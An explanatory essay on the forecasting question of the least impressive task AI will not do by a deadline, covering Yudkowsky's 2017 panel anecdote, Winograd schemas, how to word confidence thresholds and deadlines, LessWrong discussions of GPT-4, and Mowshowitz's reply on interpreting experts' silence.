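# Asking experts for the least impressive thing AI will not do within a few years: how to use the question and what its answers miss

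## The question and the panel at which it was asked

The least-impressive question is a request for forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) to name the least impressive thing they are confident AI will not be able to do by a given date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, describes putting the question to a panel of AI researchers in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were "very confident cannot be done" within two years.

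The respondent has to find the limit of his or her own confidence. Predicting in 2017 that AI would not be running a hospital by 2019 was fairly safe but uninformative. Household chores and school exercises are harder to rule out, because next year's software may manage some of them. If "very confident" means at least 95% sure, the answer is the least impressive task that the respondent gives AI a 5% chance or less of managing in time. The respondent is then claiming both that AI will not do this task by the deadline and that he or she is less sure about anything less impressive. The second claim makes the answer informative, because it shows how far the respondent thinks the field could move in that time.

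### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays. A system that could learn law, accounting and chemistry about as well as a capable graduate would be close to AGI.

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or another major AI milestone will arrive, such as "probably in the 2040s." A forecast's horizon is the period it covers, so a claim about what translation software will do by this time next year has a one-year horizon.

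Forecasters who are honest about their uncertainty often give a range instead of a single date. A credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability. If a forecaster is 80% sure that a milestone will fall between 2030 and 2070, that range is their 80% credible interval. The less a person knows, the wider the interval should be.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. A forecaster who assigns 90% to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about ninety come true. A single forecast shows very little about calibration, since even a claim correctly assigned 90% fails one time in ten.

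### The panel

The panel consisted of well-known AI researchers. By Yudkowsky's account, most of them nodded and agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. During audience questions, Yudkowsky stood up, said the panel had told everyone that progress would not be that fast, and asked his question to get something more concrete.

After a silence, only two panellists replied, more tentatively than they had spoken when they placed AGI decades away. (That comparison implies that both belonged to the talkative majority, not the quiet pair.) One answer was "a robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them". The other was a score of 80 or 90% on a test of language understanding that uses sentences known as Winograd schemas. The panellist who chose it mentioned a recent result of 50 to 60% and felt "quite confident" that no technique would reach the higher figure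 within two years.

The only full account of this exchange is by Yudkowsky, who asked the question. He does not name or date the conference, or identify the two people who replied. The only person he places there is Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. He says in an aside that everyone knew that if they named something insufficiently impossible, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. The panel probably took place about a year before the essay, because Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that the Winograd forecast had one year left to run. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay as a new post. Yudkowsky discussed its main thesis again with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, in a conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), but he did not retell the story of the panel.

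The two answers are more reliable than the rest of the story because they are specific and Yudkowsky gives them as quotations. For how long the silence lasted and how confident the panellists had sounded beforehand, we have only his impressions. He disagreed with the panellists, and he wrote his account months later to support an argument.

### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two and contain the same pronoun, which refers to something different in each. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test around 2010 and named it after an example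 in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis.

People resolve such sentences without noticing the ambiguity. Both sentences have the same grammar, so grammar cannot be what guides them. Levesque supposed that readers use common knowledge, here about what happens when someone tries to put one object inside another, and that a machine would need the same knowledge. He also set rules to exclude pairs that a program could resolve by noticing which words tend to occur together, such as one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast.

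The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks which of two options the pronoun refers to. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong, so its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing. Human volunteers scored above 90% in nearly all the studies that Kocijan and colleagues list. The useful range of scores therefore runs from about 50% to somewhere in the nineties, and a program that scores 55% is barely better than guessing.

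Researchers held the challenge as a formal contest only once, in 2016, and the results help explain the panellist's figures. The best of the six systems scored 58% on a set of 60 closely related pronoun problems. The panellist was in effect predicting that AI would not go from slightly better than a coin toss to nearly human performance in two years. Many specialists would have thought that a safe forecast, since the inferences looked far beyond the technology of the day, but language models passed 90% in 2019. The challenge had doubters from the start, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 2011 he warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

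Both answers describe things that an ordinary ten-year-old can do. Taken at face value, they were bold forecasts, because they predicted that AI would still be unable to do such things two years later. Yudkowsky was interested mainly in how hard it had been to get any answer at all.

### What Yudkowsky concluded

The panel takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay on whether any event will ever make it generally accepted that AGI is near. Yudkowsky argues that nothing short of AGI itself will. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. People in company look to see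 whether others are alarmed, while trying to appear calm themselves. On this reading, a fire alarm is useful mainly for social reasons. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell is, but once the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching, but none that everyone will accept as conclusive. His example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. Some people had predicted that AI would master Go only when AGI was near. After AlphaGo won, others could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than anyone thought, and no one could prove them wrong. Yudkowsky is arguing against the proposal that work on AI alignment (making advanced AI pursue the goals its builders intend) can wait until AGI is visibly close. If no sign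 will settle the matter, people who wait for one will wait too long.

A defender of waiting can reply that experts already know AGI is decades away. Much of the essay attacks that reply. Yudkowsky points out that in 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. Not seeing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He adds that breakthroughs depend on knowledge that the best-informed people have and most experts lack, and that tools improve, so a task that was barely possible for the whole field a few years ago may now take a graduate student a week. These are reasons to think the experts' estimates are poor. The panel story supports his harsher charge that much of the confident talk does not come from estimating anything, and that the trouble is "no models" rather than wrong ones.

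A model here means a working picture of how machine learning advances, detailed enough to rule out some results. Someone who can rule out a feat within ten years can also rule it out within two, and should be able to rule out many more, including much less impressive ones, because two years leave less room for progress. Every panellist who thought AGI was decades away already had one safe answer to the question, AGI itself. Yudkowsky was asking how much less impressive a feat could be before they were no longer confident in ruling it out. Someone with a model, he argues, should have had such predictions ready. He took the silence and the hesitant replies to mean that the panellists had not consulted their picture of the field until he asked, and that they had agreed earlier because they wanted to dampen hype and please the audience.

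Yudkowsky also thought that most of the panelists knew their profession well enough to realize, once they tried, how hard it is to set limits on a fast-moving field, and that they needed wide credible intervals. He considered predicting two years ahead hard and ten years ahead "laughably hard". The inference does not imply that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky said that most talk of its being near had no model behind it. Readers objected in the comments, arguing among other things that a person can hold a reasonable long-range view without having short-range predictions ready.

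### Asking for a date instead

To learn what someone expects of AI, people more often ask what year AGI will arrive. The panel had given a loose answer to that question, "decades away," without visible effort. This may be partly because nobody can check that answer for decades, and a person can give it from a general sense of how difficult everything seems. A claim about dishes or pronouns can be checked in two years, and to make it the speaker has to think about particular machines and what is holding them back.

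The dates people give also depend on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey in which Grace and colleagues collected forecasts from 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked one group when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the group's combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening within 121 years. They asked another, randomly chosen group the same question about every task, which sounds like much the same thing, and that group's combined forecast gave an even chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers were giving estimates they had no means of making.

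Earlier questions in the survey may explain some of the gap. As two commenters noted under Yudkowsky's essay, the first group had already given dates for the automation of several particular occupations, including one they expected to take especially long to automate. They may then have felt they had to give a later date for "all occupations". This makes the respondents look less careless than Yudkowsky suggested, but a forecast that a few preliminary questions can help move by 77 years has little basis. Another commenter, who thought AGI was probably farther away than Yudkowsky did, admitted that the dates she gave when pressed had turned out to be inconsistent with each other.

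Forecasts of dates are still useful because governments and laboratories need at least a rough distribution over years to decide how much time they have to prepare. Answers to the least-impressive question, such as that no robot will unload a dishwasher by 2019, do not provide that distribution, even when they prove correct.

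## Wording the question

Yudkowsky asked his question in one spoken sentence, so the panellists had to work out what he meant by "impressive", how sure "very confident" meant they should be, and what kind of attempt would count. Two people with the same view of the field could name very different tasks just because they interpreted the question differently.

Three discussions on the web forum LessWrong show the effect of changing the question's wording. All three were about GPT-4, which the company OpenAI had not yet released. Participants knew its predecessor GPT-3, a language model that writes by predicting how a text continues. *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* appeared in 2021. *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do* followed in August 2022, and a reversed version, *What’s the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, appeared days later.

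### What counts as impressive

A task can be impressive because people find it hard, because current AI is nowhere near doing it, because someone would pay for it, or because it would make the news. Tasks often rank differently on these measures. Emptying a dishwasher, for example, is easy for a person but was very hard for the robots of 2017.

Difficulty for people is the easiest standard to apply, since a panel and its audience will roughly agree about what a ten-year-old can do. But AI does not acquire abilities in order of human difficulty. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay from shortly before GPT-4 came out, says that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate well between many languages, and that no GPT model of the time could read Morse code. A respondent who ranks tasks by human difficulty will tend to pick a task like these, which is easy for people but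 unusually hard for AI. The forecast may be correct and still reveal little about how far the field will get.

Difficulty for current AI is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted to ask about, because it shows how much progress a respondent thinks is possible. The panellist who chose Winograd schemas answered this way, naming the current score and a higher one. But outsiders cannot judge such answers, and insiders disagree about which tasks are harder for AI. In the reversed thread, one participant expected that within five years AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Another, who had a background in mathematics, guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for AI.

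If impressiveness is judged by economic usefulness, wages provide a rough common scale, and the answers are directly relevant to jobs and investment. But the answers also depend on prices, regulation and customers' habits, so a respondent may be sure that AI will not take over some job for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Public reaction is the right standard if the asker wants to know what would change people's minds. It is also the least stable standard, because a feat can stop seeming remarkable soon after a machine does it.

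The reversed question told participants to distinguish "impressive" from "surprising", and to take "impressive" as meaning something like economically useful, as good as a human expert, or startlingly creative. Its example of a surprising but unimpressive task was reversing a long text. A patient child or a one-line program can do that, but it would have been surprising in GPT-4 because language models process text in chunks that often hold several letters.

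The question also needs "impressive" to mean something other than "surprising". A participant in the 2022 least-impressive thread pointed out that the surer someone is that a model will fail at a task, the more its success will surprise them. Success at either of two tasks that a respondent gives a 5% chance would therefore be equally surprising, however much the tasks differed in other ways, so the respondent needs some other scale to decide which is less impressive.

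For a general audience, it is probably best to judge how impressive a task is by how much training and time an ordinary adult would need to do it. Most of the oddities disappear if the asker also lets the AI use tools, as explained below.

### How sure is "very confident"?

Greenspan and Loftus (2024), in *Interpreting eyewitness confidence*, tested "very confident", the phrase that Yudkowsky used. They asked 146 people to read statements supposedly made by witnesses who had picked someone out of a police line-up, and to turn each into a percentage. Readers put "very confident" at 86% on average when witnesses said it in their own words, and at 78% when it was the second-highest option on a five-point scale. In two smaller studies, only 60% and 53% of readers took "completely certain" to mean 100%.

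These averages are about eyewitnesses, so they may not apply exactly to forecasters. Still, someone who is 86% sure that AI will not do a task gives it a 14% chance of doing so, nearly three times the 5% that a 95% threshold allows.

Other phrases are no less ambiguous. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski published the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 expressions. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of their answers. The last column below leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

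| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

A panellist who calls a feat "highly unlikely" may mean one chance in a hundred or one in five. Expertise does not remove this ambiguity. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a 50% chance or less when it described triggering an avalanche.

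The reading affects which task a person names. One participant in the 2022 thread offered odds on three failures by GPT-4: 4 to 1 (about 80%) that it could not write limericks that reliably rhymed and scanned, 12 to 1 (about 92%) that it could not beat the participant, a weak player, at chess, and 30 to 1 (about 97%) that it could not solve a maze drawn in text characters. Asked for something they were "very confident" about, this person could have named any of the three, depending on how they read the phrase, but if asked for something at least 95% likely, they could have named only the maze.

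*Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) cites research suggesting that speakers like vague phrases because vagueness protects their credibility when a forecast fails. Listeners prefer numbers. In the paper's experiment with 200 people, participants put a lower value on lottery tickets with medium or high chances of winning when they learned the chances in words, even if they had translated the words correctly.

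In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding the numbers into the broad bands that common phrases imply consistently reduced accuracy. This is evidence against a better argument for words, which is that an exact figure implies more knowledge than anyone has. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The least-impressive question asks about events that the respondent considers rare, so the finding is relevant, though forecasts about technology may be harder to refine than forecasts about politics.

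The question itself should give the required confidence level as a number. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what the probability phrases meant. Average agreement with the official meanings was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside them. A linked table of definitions, or one that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. Experts would probably not read a definition of "very confident" on a handout, so it is simpler to say "at least 95% sure" instead.

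The asker should also choose the probability instead of letting respondents supply their own. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that more than half of the estimates in *CAPphrase* were multiples of ten, and that one person in five rounded every answer. Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, but rounding 99% to 95% makes the stated chance of error five times as large.

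A confidence threshold of 80% produces bolder answers, but one in five should fail even if the respondents are well calibrated. At 99%, respondents have to distinguish a 1% chance of being wrong from a 2% chance, and many will choose a feat so impressive that it is safe to say AI won't achieve it. A threshold near 95% is a reasonable compromise. The asker can also set a maximum confidence. When a participant in the 2021 thread suggested that GPT-4 would not play Go better than DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, someone replied by asking for a claim they held with less than 80% confidence but would still bet on at odds of 2 to 1. That limits answers to claims held with about 67% to 80% confidence, which excludes one as safe as the Go prediction.

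### A date or the next model

Yudkowsky set a deadline of two years. A calendar date is easy to check and covers everything that might happen before it, including work at companies the respondent has never heard of and methods nobody has thought of yet. That breadth suits a question about the whole field, but is less suited to a technical argument, such as one about how much a language model gains from being made larger. For that kind of argument, the GPT-4 threads used the next model as the deadline.

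A named model that does not exist yet is hard to reason about. In the 2021 thread, someone objected that GPT-4 was vaporware and could therefore do whatever one imagined. The asker then defined it as a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI released before the end of 2022, with "GPT" in its name and at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) records that OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, too late to meet this definition. The condition about parameters could not have been checked anyway, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size.

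In August 2022, the asker of the second question did not know GPT-4's size, design or training. The asker thought it might be no larger than GPT-3 if it learned from text alone, and that a larger model would probably have to handle images or other material too. The asker therefore told participants to state their assumptions, in the form "a model of this type and size can't do that". This separates a forecast about ability from a guess about a company's plans, but an answer no longer counts if its assumption turns out false, which can let a respondent escape a bad forecast.

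Unless the question states assumptions about developers' plans, the probability someone gives can depend more on a guess about those plans than on how hard the task is. One participant predicted that GPT-4 would not learn an unfamiliar board game from written rules as well as an average human beginner. Another participant gave this prediction about a 70% chance of being right, and said most of the remaining 30% came from the possibility that OpenAI had trained the model on images and games, in stages loosely like a human education.

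The board-game prediction, which the same thread gives in full, deals with the problem well. It came with a probability of about 90%. It covered whatever OpenAI called GPT-4, or any clear successor to GPT-3 "regardless of size", provided OpenAI revealed the model within two years and had not trained it specifically on that task. Anyone who uses a model as the deadline should copy this wording and add a final date in case the model never appears.

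The question also needs to specify the product's version, because companies keep changing products after release. Carlini (2023) built an online game in which players forecast whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly, and specified GPT-4 "as it was immediately at launch". For most panels, using a calendar date avoids these problems.

### Training, tools, money and proof

Whether AI can do a task often depends on how much help it gets. Participants in the 2021 thread doubted that GPT-4 would multiply five-digit numbers reliably, but one became less sure of this after realising how easily a company could generate practice sums. Instructions matter too. In the 2022 thread, GPT-4 got 12,345 × 13,579 wrong when a participant asked it to work step by step. It got the right answer when someone used three prompts in sequence, telling it to write out the partial products, check them,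 and then add them one at a time. A sceptic had asked in 2021 how anyone would know that they had found "the right prompt".

Much of the help comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions for a task. One participant was 90% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to give today's date, but lowered that to 80% when another pointed out that a rival company's model could already look things up. OpenAI later seems to have put the date into the text that GPT-4 receives before a conversation, which let it give the date without any advance in the model.

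An asker can forbid special training and tools to test whether an ability arises without anyone building for it. That is closer to what people mean by general intelligence, but outsiders seldom know what a company has trained its model on. The asker can instead allow everything, as in one panellist's prediction that AI would not get high Winograd scores whatever techniques people used. Such a claim is easier to check and reflects how people use AI. Allowing everything also rules out answers like reversing text, since any model that can run a short program will get those tasks right. But the respondent then has to allow for the chance that someone builds a system for that one task, which makes it harder to be 95% sure.

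The person who bet on the maze had a sensible rule for a question about the model alone. An outside program could call GPT-4 any number of times, as long as the maze-solving logic was in GPT-4 and not in the program.

The question also needs a spending limit, for a similar reason. One participant was more than 99% sure that GPT-4 would not run at a reasonable speed on a home gaming computer, which is a forecast about hardware more than about ability. Experts can safely rule out almost any task if the budget is small enough, while an unlimited budget lets a system make thousands of attempts until one succeeds. A cap on the cost of each attempt is enough, and the asker can leave development spending open.

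Yudkowsky also asked what "cannot be done". Taken literally, this covers results that a laboratory keeps secret and feats that nobody has attempted, and no outsider could settle a dispute about either. If the question asks for a public demonstration, people can check the answer, but the respondent gets undeserved credit whenever a company keeps quiet or nobody tries. Unimpressive tasks may well go untried, since few people will publish a demonstration of something dull. It helps to also count later tests of systems that were available to the public by the deadline.

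### Asking for the most impressive thing instead

For the reversed question, participants had to name the most impressive thing that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of being able to do. They were to adjust their first idea to reach that probability, making it more impressive if it was too likely and less impressive if it was too unlikely. The asker accepted anything from about 1% to 10%.

One participant, following this procedure, began with GPT-4 being accurate enough to teach new skills to people who study on their own, and gave this a probability of 50% or more. In the next version, GPT-4 would also ask students what they already understood, correct their particular mistakes and choose suitable exercises, roughly as well as an average professional tutor. The participant meant this to be the 5% answer, but on reflection thought it was more like 10–20%, so added useful brainstorming on graduate-level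 research questions and stopped there. Readers can learn more from the successive versions than from the last one alone, because they can see what the participant thought would make the task harder, and by how much.

If AI always mastered less impressive tasks first, the original question and the reversed one would have the same answer at a 5% threshold. The least impressive task with at most a 5% chance would also be the most impressive task with at least a 5% chance. But the two answers can differ widely in impressiveness. A person could, without contradiction, give GPT-4 a 5% chance of solving a text maze and a 5% chance of helping with graduate research. The size of the gap indicates how poorly that person thinks human difficulty predicts which tasks will be hard for AI.

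The reversed form suits people who dislike declaring things impossible, and it brings out hopes and fears that the original question does not. It is a weaker test of confident claims that progress will be slow, because a respondent can give a remarkable feat a 5% chance without committing to any limit on ordinary ones. Its instruction to keep adjusting the task is still worth using in the original question, where respondents would adjust towards easier tasks instead.

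### A model wording

For a panel meeting at the end of 2026, a full version could run:

> Name the least impressive task that you are at least 95% sure no AI system will do by 31 December 2028. One task is less impressive than another if an ordinary adult would need less training and time to do it. Any method counts, including special training, tools and extra software, but no person may do part of the task, and each attempt may cost at most $1,000 to run. The task counts as done if someone publicly demonstrates an AI system doing it by that date, or if a later test shows that a system available to the public by that date can do it. Before you answer, make the task easier until you are no longer 95% sure, then go back one step.

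The full question is too long to ask aloud from the audience. A spoken version can keep the parts that change answers most: "What is the least impressive thing that you're 95% sure no AI will do by the end of 2028, by any method?"

Someone in the 2021 thread asked whether GPT-4 could "do my taxes", which is a vague description of a task. The reply treated this as a question about arithmetic. GPT-3 could not reliably multiply even two-digit numbers, and the person replying did not expect GPT-4 to be accurate enough either. The person asking may have meant sorting receipts, finding deductions or filing the forms.

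Suppose a respondent at the end of 2021 is answering the model wording, with a deadline of 31 December 2023, and starts from "It won't be able to do my taxes". She first thinks of a freelancer with income from three countries, and is 99% sure AI won't be able to do that return. She then tries an easier case, with one salary and the figures already typed in. Ordinary tax software can handle that, and the wording allows any method, so she is no longer sure at all. She makes the task harder again and settles on this: "I am 95% sure that by 31 December 2023 no AI system will prepare a correct US federal tax return for a couple with two salaries and one rented-out flat, working only from photographs of their papers, for $1,000 or less." Her doubt is now about whether AI can make sense of a household's paperwork, not whether it can do the arithmetic. She still has to say who will decide whether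 the return is correct.

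## Choosing the setting and interpreting silence

Even when the question is carefully worded, the asker still has to interpret the response. Yudkowsky's panel responded mostly with silence, and he concluded that the panellists had no model of progress in machine learning. In October 2017, the same month as the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published a reply defending them. He agreed that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, and that most public talk about when it would arrive was not based on a model. But he thought the silence was poor evidence that the panellists lacked one, because an expert with an excellent model would have hesitated too.

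### Why an expert might stay silent

Mowshowitz imagines a forecaster with a perfectly detailed model of AI's future. If someone asks for the chance that a machine will put away the dishes within two years, the forecaster does some arithmetic and says 3.74%. Yudkowsky's question takes far more work because it does not name the task. The forecaster has to decide what "very confident" and "impressive" mean and guess how the audience will understand them. The forecaster then has to think of many unimpressive tasks, estimate the chance that AI will do each one, discard those it might well manage, and compare the rest. Nobody does this in advance for every confidence level and deadline that a stranger might choose.

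One commenter under the reply, who had a doctorate in physics, expected to need a long time just to work out what an answer would look like and thought they might panic if asked in front of a crowd. Given time, they could answer by listing things AI would not do in two years and picking the least impressive.

All this is a good answer to the complaint in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the panellists should have had predictions "queued up and ready to go". It explains a pause of several minutes, but it would not explain why an expert still had nothing to offer after a week.

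Mowshowitz thinks an expert who does find an answer has little to gain by saying it aloud. Suppose a panellist says AI will not reach 80% on Winograd schemas. If the best score at the deadline is 78%, the forecast was right but looks lucky. If it is 60%, people will say the panellist should have named something easier. If it is 85%, they may laugh, stop trusting the panellist, or panic about how fast AI is moving. An answer that deserves 98% confidence sounds absurdly timid to most people, and a speaker who invents one on the spot is probably overconfident in it.

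These predictions are more likely to embarrass a profession than any one of its members. If ten panellists each name a task and are each rightly 95% sure that AI will not do it, there is still about a 40% chance that AI will do at least one of the ten (assuming the outcomes are independent), and newspapers would report the wrong prediction rather than the correct ones.

Saying AGI is decades away carries no such risk. As Mowshowitz points out, people who say AGI is near look foolish if it fails to arrive, and if it does arrive, nobody will care what they said. So it is comfortable to answer "decades" to a long-range question and to stay silent on a short-range one. He suspected that these incentives explained most of what people said about AI. His disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much this particular panel proved.

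Another commenter defended the question by arguing that the panellists' views could influence policy, so someone should test their confidence in public even without expecting a good answer. That is a fair reason to ask, but it does not make the silence more informative, because high stakes also give experts more reason to keep quiet.

### The target effect

Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that Demis Hassabis was in the room and might have DeepMind do whatever the panellists named. Mowshowitz took this seriously as a problem for the forecaster, since naming a task might lead someone to work on it and make the forecast less likely to hold.

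A small effect can matter when the threshold is strict. Suppose a roboticist thinks AI has a 3% chance of doing the dishwasher task if nobody pays it special attention. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory will take up her challenge, and that a determined effort would succeed 30% of the time. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 5.7%. Naming the task therefore lowers her confidence that AI won't do it from 97% to 94.3%, which is below the 95% threshold. She must name a harder task instead, which makes her look more impressed by AI than she is.

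Mowshowitz wondered whether Yudkowsky's essay had itself sped up work on dishwashers or Winograd schemas. Nobody can tell from the later results, because researchers were working on both problems anyway. Naming a task publicly probably speeds up work most when the task is cheap to attempt, easy to film and not yet something anyone plans to work on. It should have little effect on a famous benchmark, which many people are already trying to beat, or on a task that needs years of work no matter who takes an interest.

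Publishing the answers can prompt laboratories to attempt the tasks. The asker can prevent this by sealing the answers until the deadline, which suits a study of experts' calibration, but then nobody may try the tasks. Publishing is better for an argument about the limits of the technology, because a laboratory that tries hard and fails provides much better evidence of what AI cannot do than two years in which nobody tried.

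### What silence shows

How much an observer should infer from silence depends on how much more often experts without a model stay silent than experts with one. Suppose that, given the incentives above, 90% of experts without a good model would say nothing, compared with 70% of those with one. An observer who began at even odds should then be about 56% confident that a silent panellist has no model. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result if the setting discourages everyone from speaking. The tentative tone of the two replies is even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz thought an honest expert should sound tentative when answering a hard question without preparation.

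Part of Yudkowsky's argument is logical and does not depend on anyone's manner. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will not come within ten years must be at least as sure that it will not come within two, so they can always give AGI as an answer. A silent panellist who believes in a long timeline therefore still rules out AGI and expects some modest improvements, but cannot say where between these they stop being confident.

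If the 5% chance of AGI over ten years is spread evenly, the chance over the first two years is only about 1%. The threshold allows 5%, so the person can also safely exclude some tasks that are somewhat likelier than AGI. How much less impressive those tasks can be depends on how the person thinks abilities will arrive. Someone who expects AI to improve in small steps should find a long series of tasks between today's systems and AGI, many out of reach for the next two years, while someone who expects one missing discovery to bring everything at once may find almost nothing in between.

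A narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument is still useful. Most people who are confident that AGI is far away believe that current AI lacks something important and that supplying it will take a long time. Some ordinary tasks presumably require the missing ability, so it should be safe to rule out AI doing them within two years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who worked on applications of machine learning, thought AGI was distant partly because systems were very poor at carrying over what they learned from one problem to another. She didn't name a task that AI would be unable to do within two years, but her reason suggests looking for a simple task of an unfamiliar kind, with no special training allowed. An expert who has had time to think and cannot name any task to rule out probably has no clear idea of what is missing.

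### Whether long-range views need short-range predictions

Mowshowitz doubted that believing in a long timeline requires short-range predictions. He listed many reasons AGI might be far off. Progress might be close to its limits, or problems might become exponentially harder. Companies might pursue profit in directions that do not lead to AGI, or civilisation might collapse or give up the research first. Machine learning might handle a great many practical tasks and still be the wrong kind of thing to become AGI. He said most of these views imply little about the next two years beyond a loose upper limit. He had also watched two well-informed people spend a long time looking for the source of their disagreement about timelines without short-term predictions ever coming up.

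On such views, a surprising success may be better evidence about the task than about how fast the field is moving. After computers won at Go and at two-player no-limit poker, Mowshowitz thought people should conclude mainly that contests with clear rules and easily described positions were easier than they had seemed. He thought they should also revise their view of overall progress, though perhaps not by much.

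A commenter under his reply compared the matter to climate science, which can project long-term trends without predicting the weather. Another commenter objected that a model is only as strong as the outcomes it rules out. If a person expects AGI to be distant and treats every new achievement as proof that the task was easy, no achievement can count against that view.

The second commenter's objection has a mathematical basis. A person's present confidence must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI is far off and gives AI a 10% chance of achieving some feat within two years. If two years without the feat would raise their confidence to 82%, the feat must lower it to 62%, because 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 62% = 80%. They can consistently treat both results as irrelevant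 to their view, but if they count a failure in its favour, they must count a success against it.

The climate comparison helps the panellists less than it seems to. A climatologist cannot say whether it will rain in Singapore on a given afternoon next year, but can rule out a blizzard there. Yudkowsky asked the panellists to rule something out in the same way, not to forecast which results would appear in which month. Climate scientists can also check their models against decades of measurements, while nobody has a record of earlier AGIs.

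Mowshowitz's list identifies people for whom the question is a poor test. Someone who expects research to stall in the 2030s for lack of money, or to be interrupted by a war, can reasonably be as unsure as anyone about 2028, because the expected cause of delay has not yet taken effect. An asker should find out why a person expects AGI to be distant before treating their failure to rule anything out in the near term as a weakness.

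Four years later, Yudkowsky faced a similar demand when he and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated how abruptly advanced AI would change the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano expected a gradual build-up. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he made a measurable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He invited Yudkowsky to choose almost any measurable trend and bet on it. When they discussed why powerful AI would have no weaker forerunners, Yudkowsky likened the request for earlier predictions to asking about the effect on global warming "at the Homo erectus level".

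Astral Codex Ten illustrates why his view offers so little to check. In its example, an AI's intelligence triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate never changed, yet a person who understood it perfectly would have had nothing striking to predict until the end.

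Yudkowsky can say that his position in 2017 differed from the panel's because he did not claim to know what AI would be unable to do. That distinction is reasonable, since the least-impressive question challenges confident claims about what AI will not do. But he held a firm view about how AGI would arrive, and he thought that view could be sound without implying much about the years beforehand. The panellists could have said the same about their view that AGI was far away.

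### Sceptics who answered without being asked

Some experts did have predictions ready. On 1 January 2018, less than three months after the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. Brooks (2026) was his eighth annual check of them, and in a later update he marked seven more, with dates from 2026 to 2028. Unlike the panellists, he could choose his subjects and take his time, but his list shows that a sceptic with a model can put it in a form others can check.

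Other sceptics now publish yearly predictions of what AI will not do. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. His first new prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anyone who expects AGI to take longer could say the same, so this tells us little about where Marcus thinks the limits are. Two lists from 2025 are more informative because each includes its writer's view of what is missing.

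Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argued that large language models could not stay on course through long, complicated work, and that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI. A reader asked for the easiest problem that Ruthenis was 95% confident AI would not solve by the end of 2025. Ruthenis named three things that AI would not do:

- Consistently suggest useful and non-obvious directions for Ruthenis's own research, which concerns the mathematical theory of agents.
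- Play games like Pokémon competently without training for them.
- Stop falling for a whole class of silly trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

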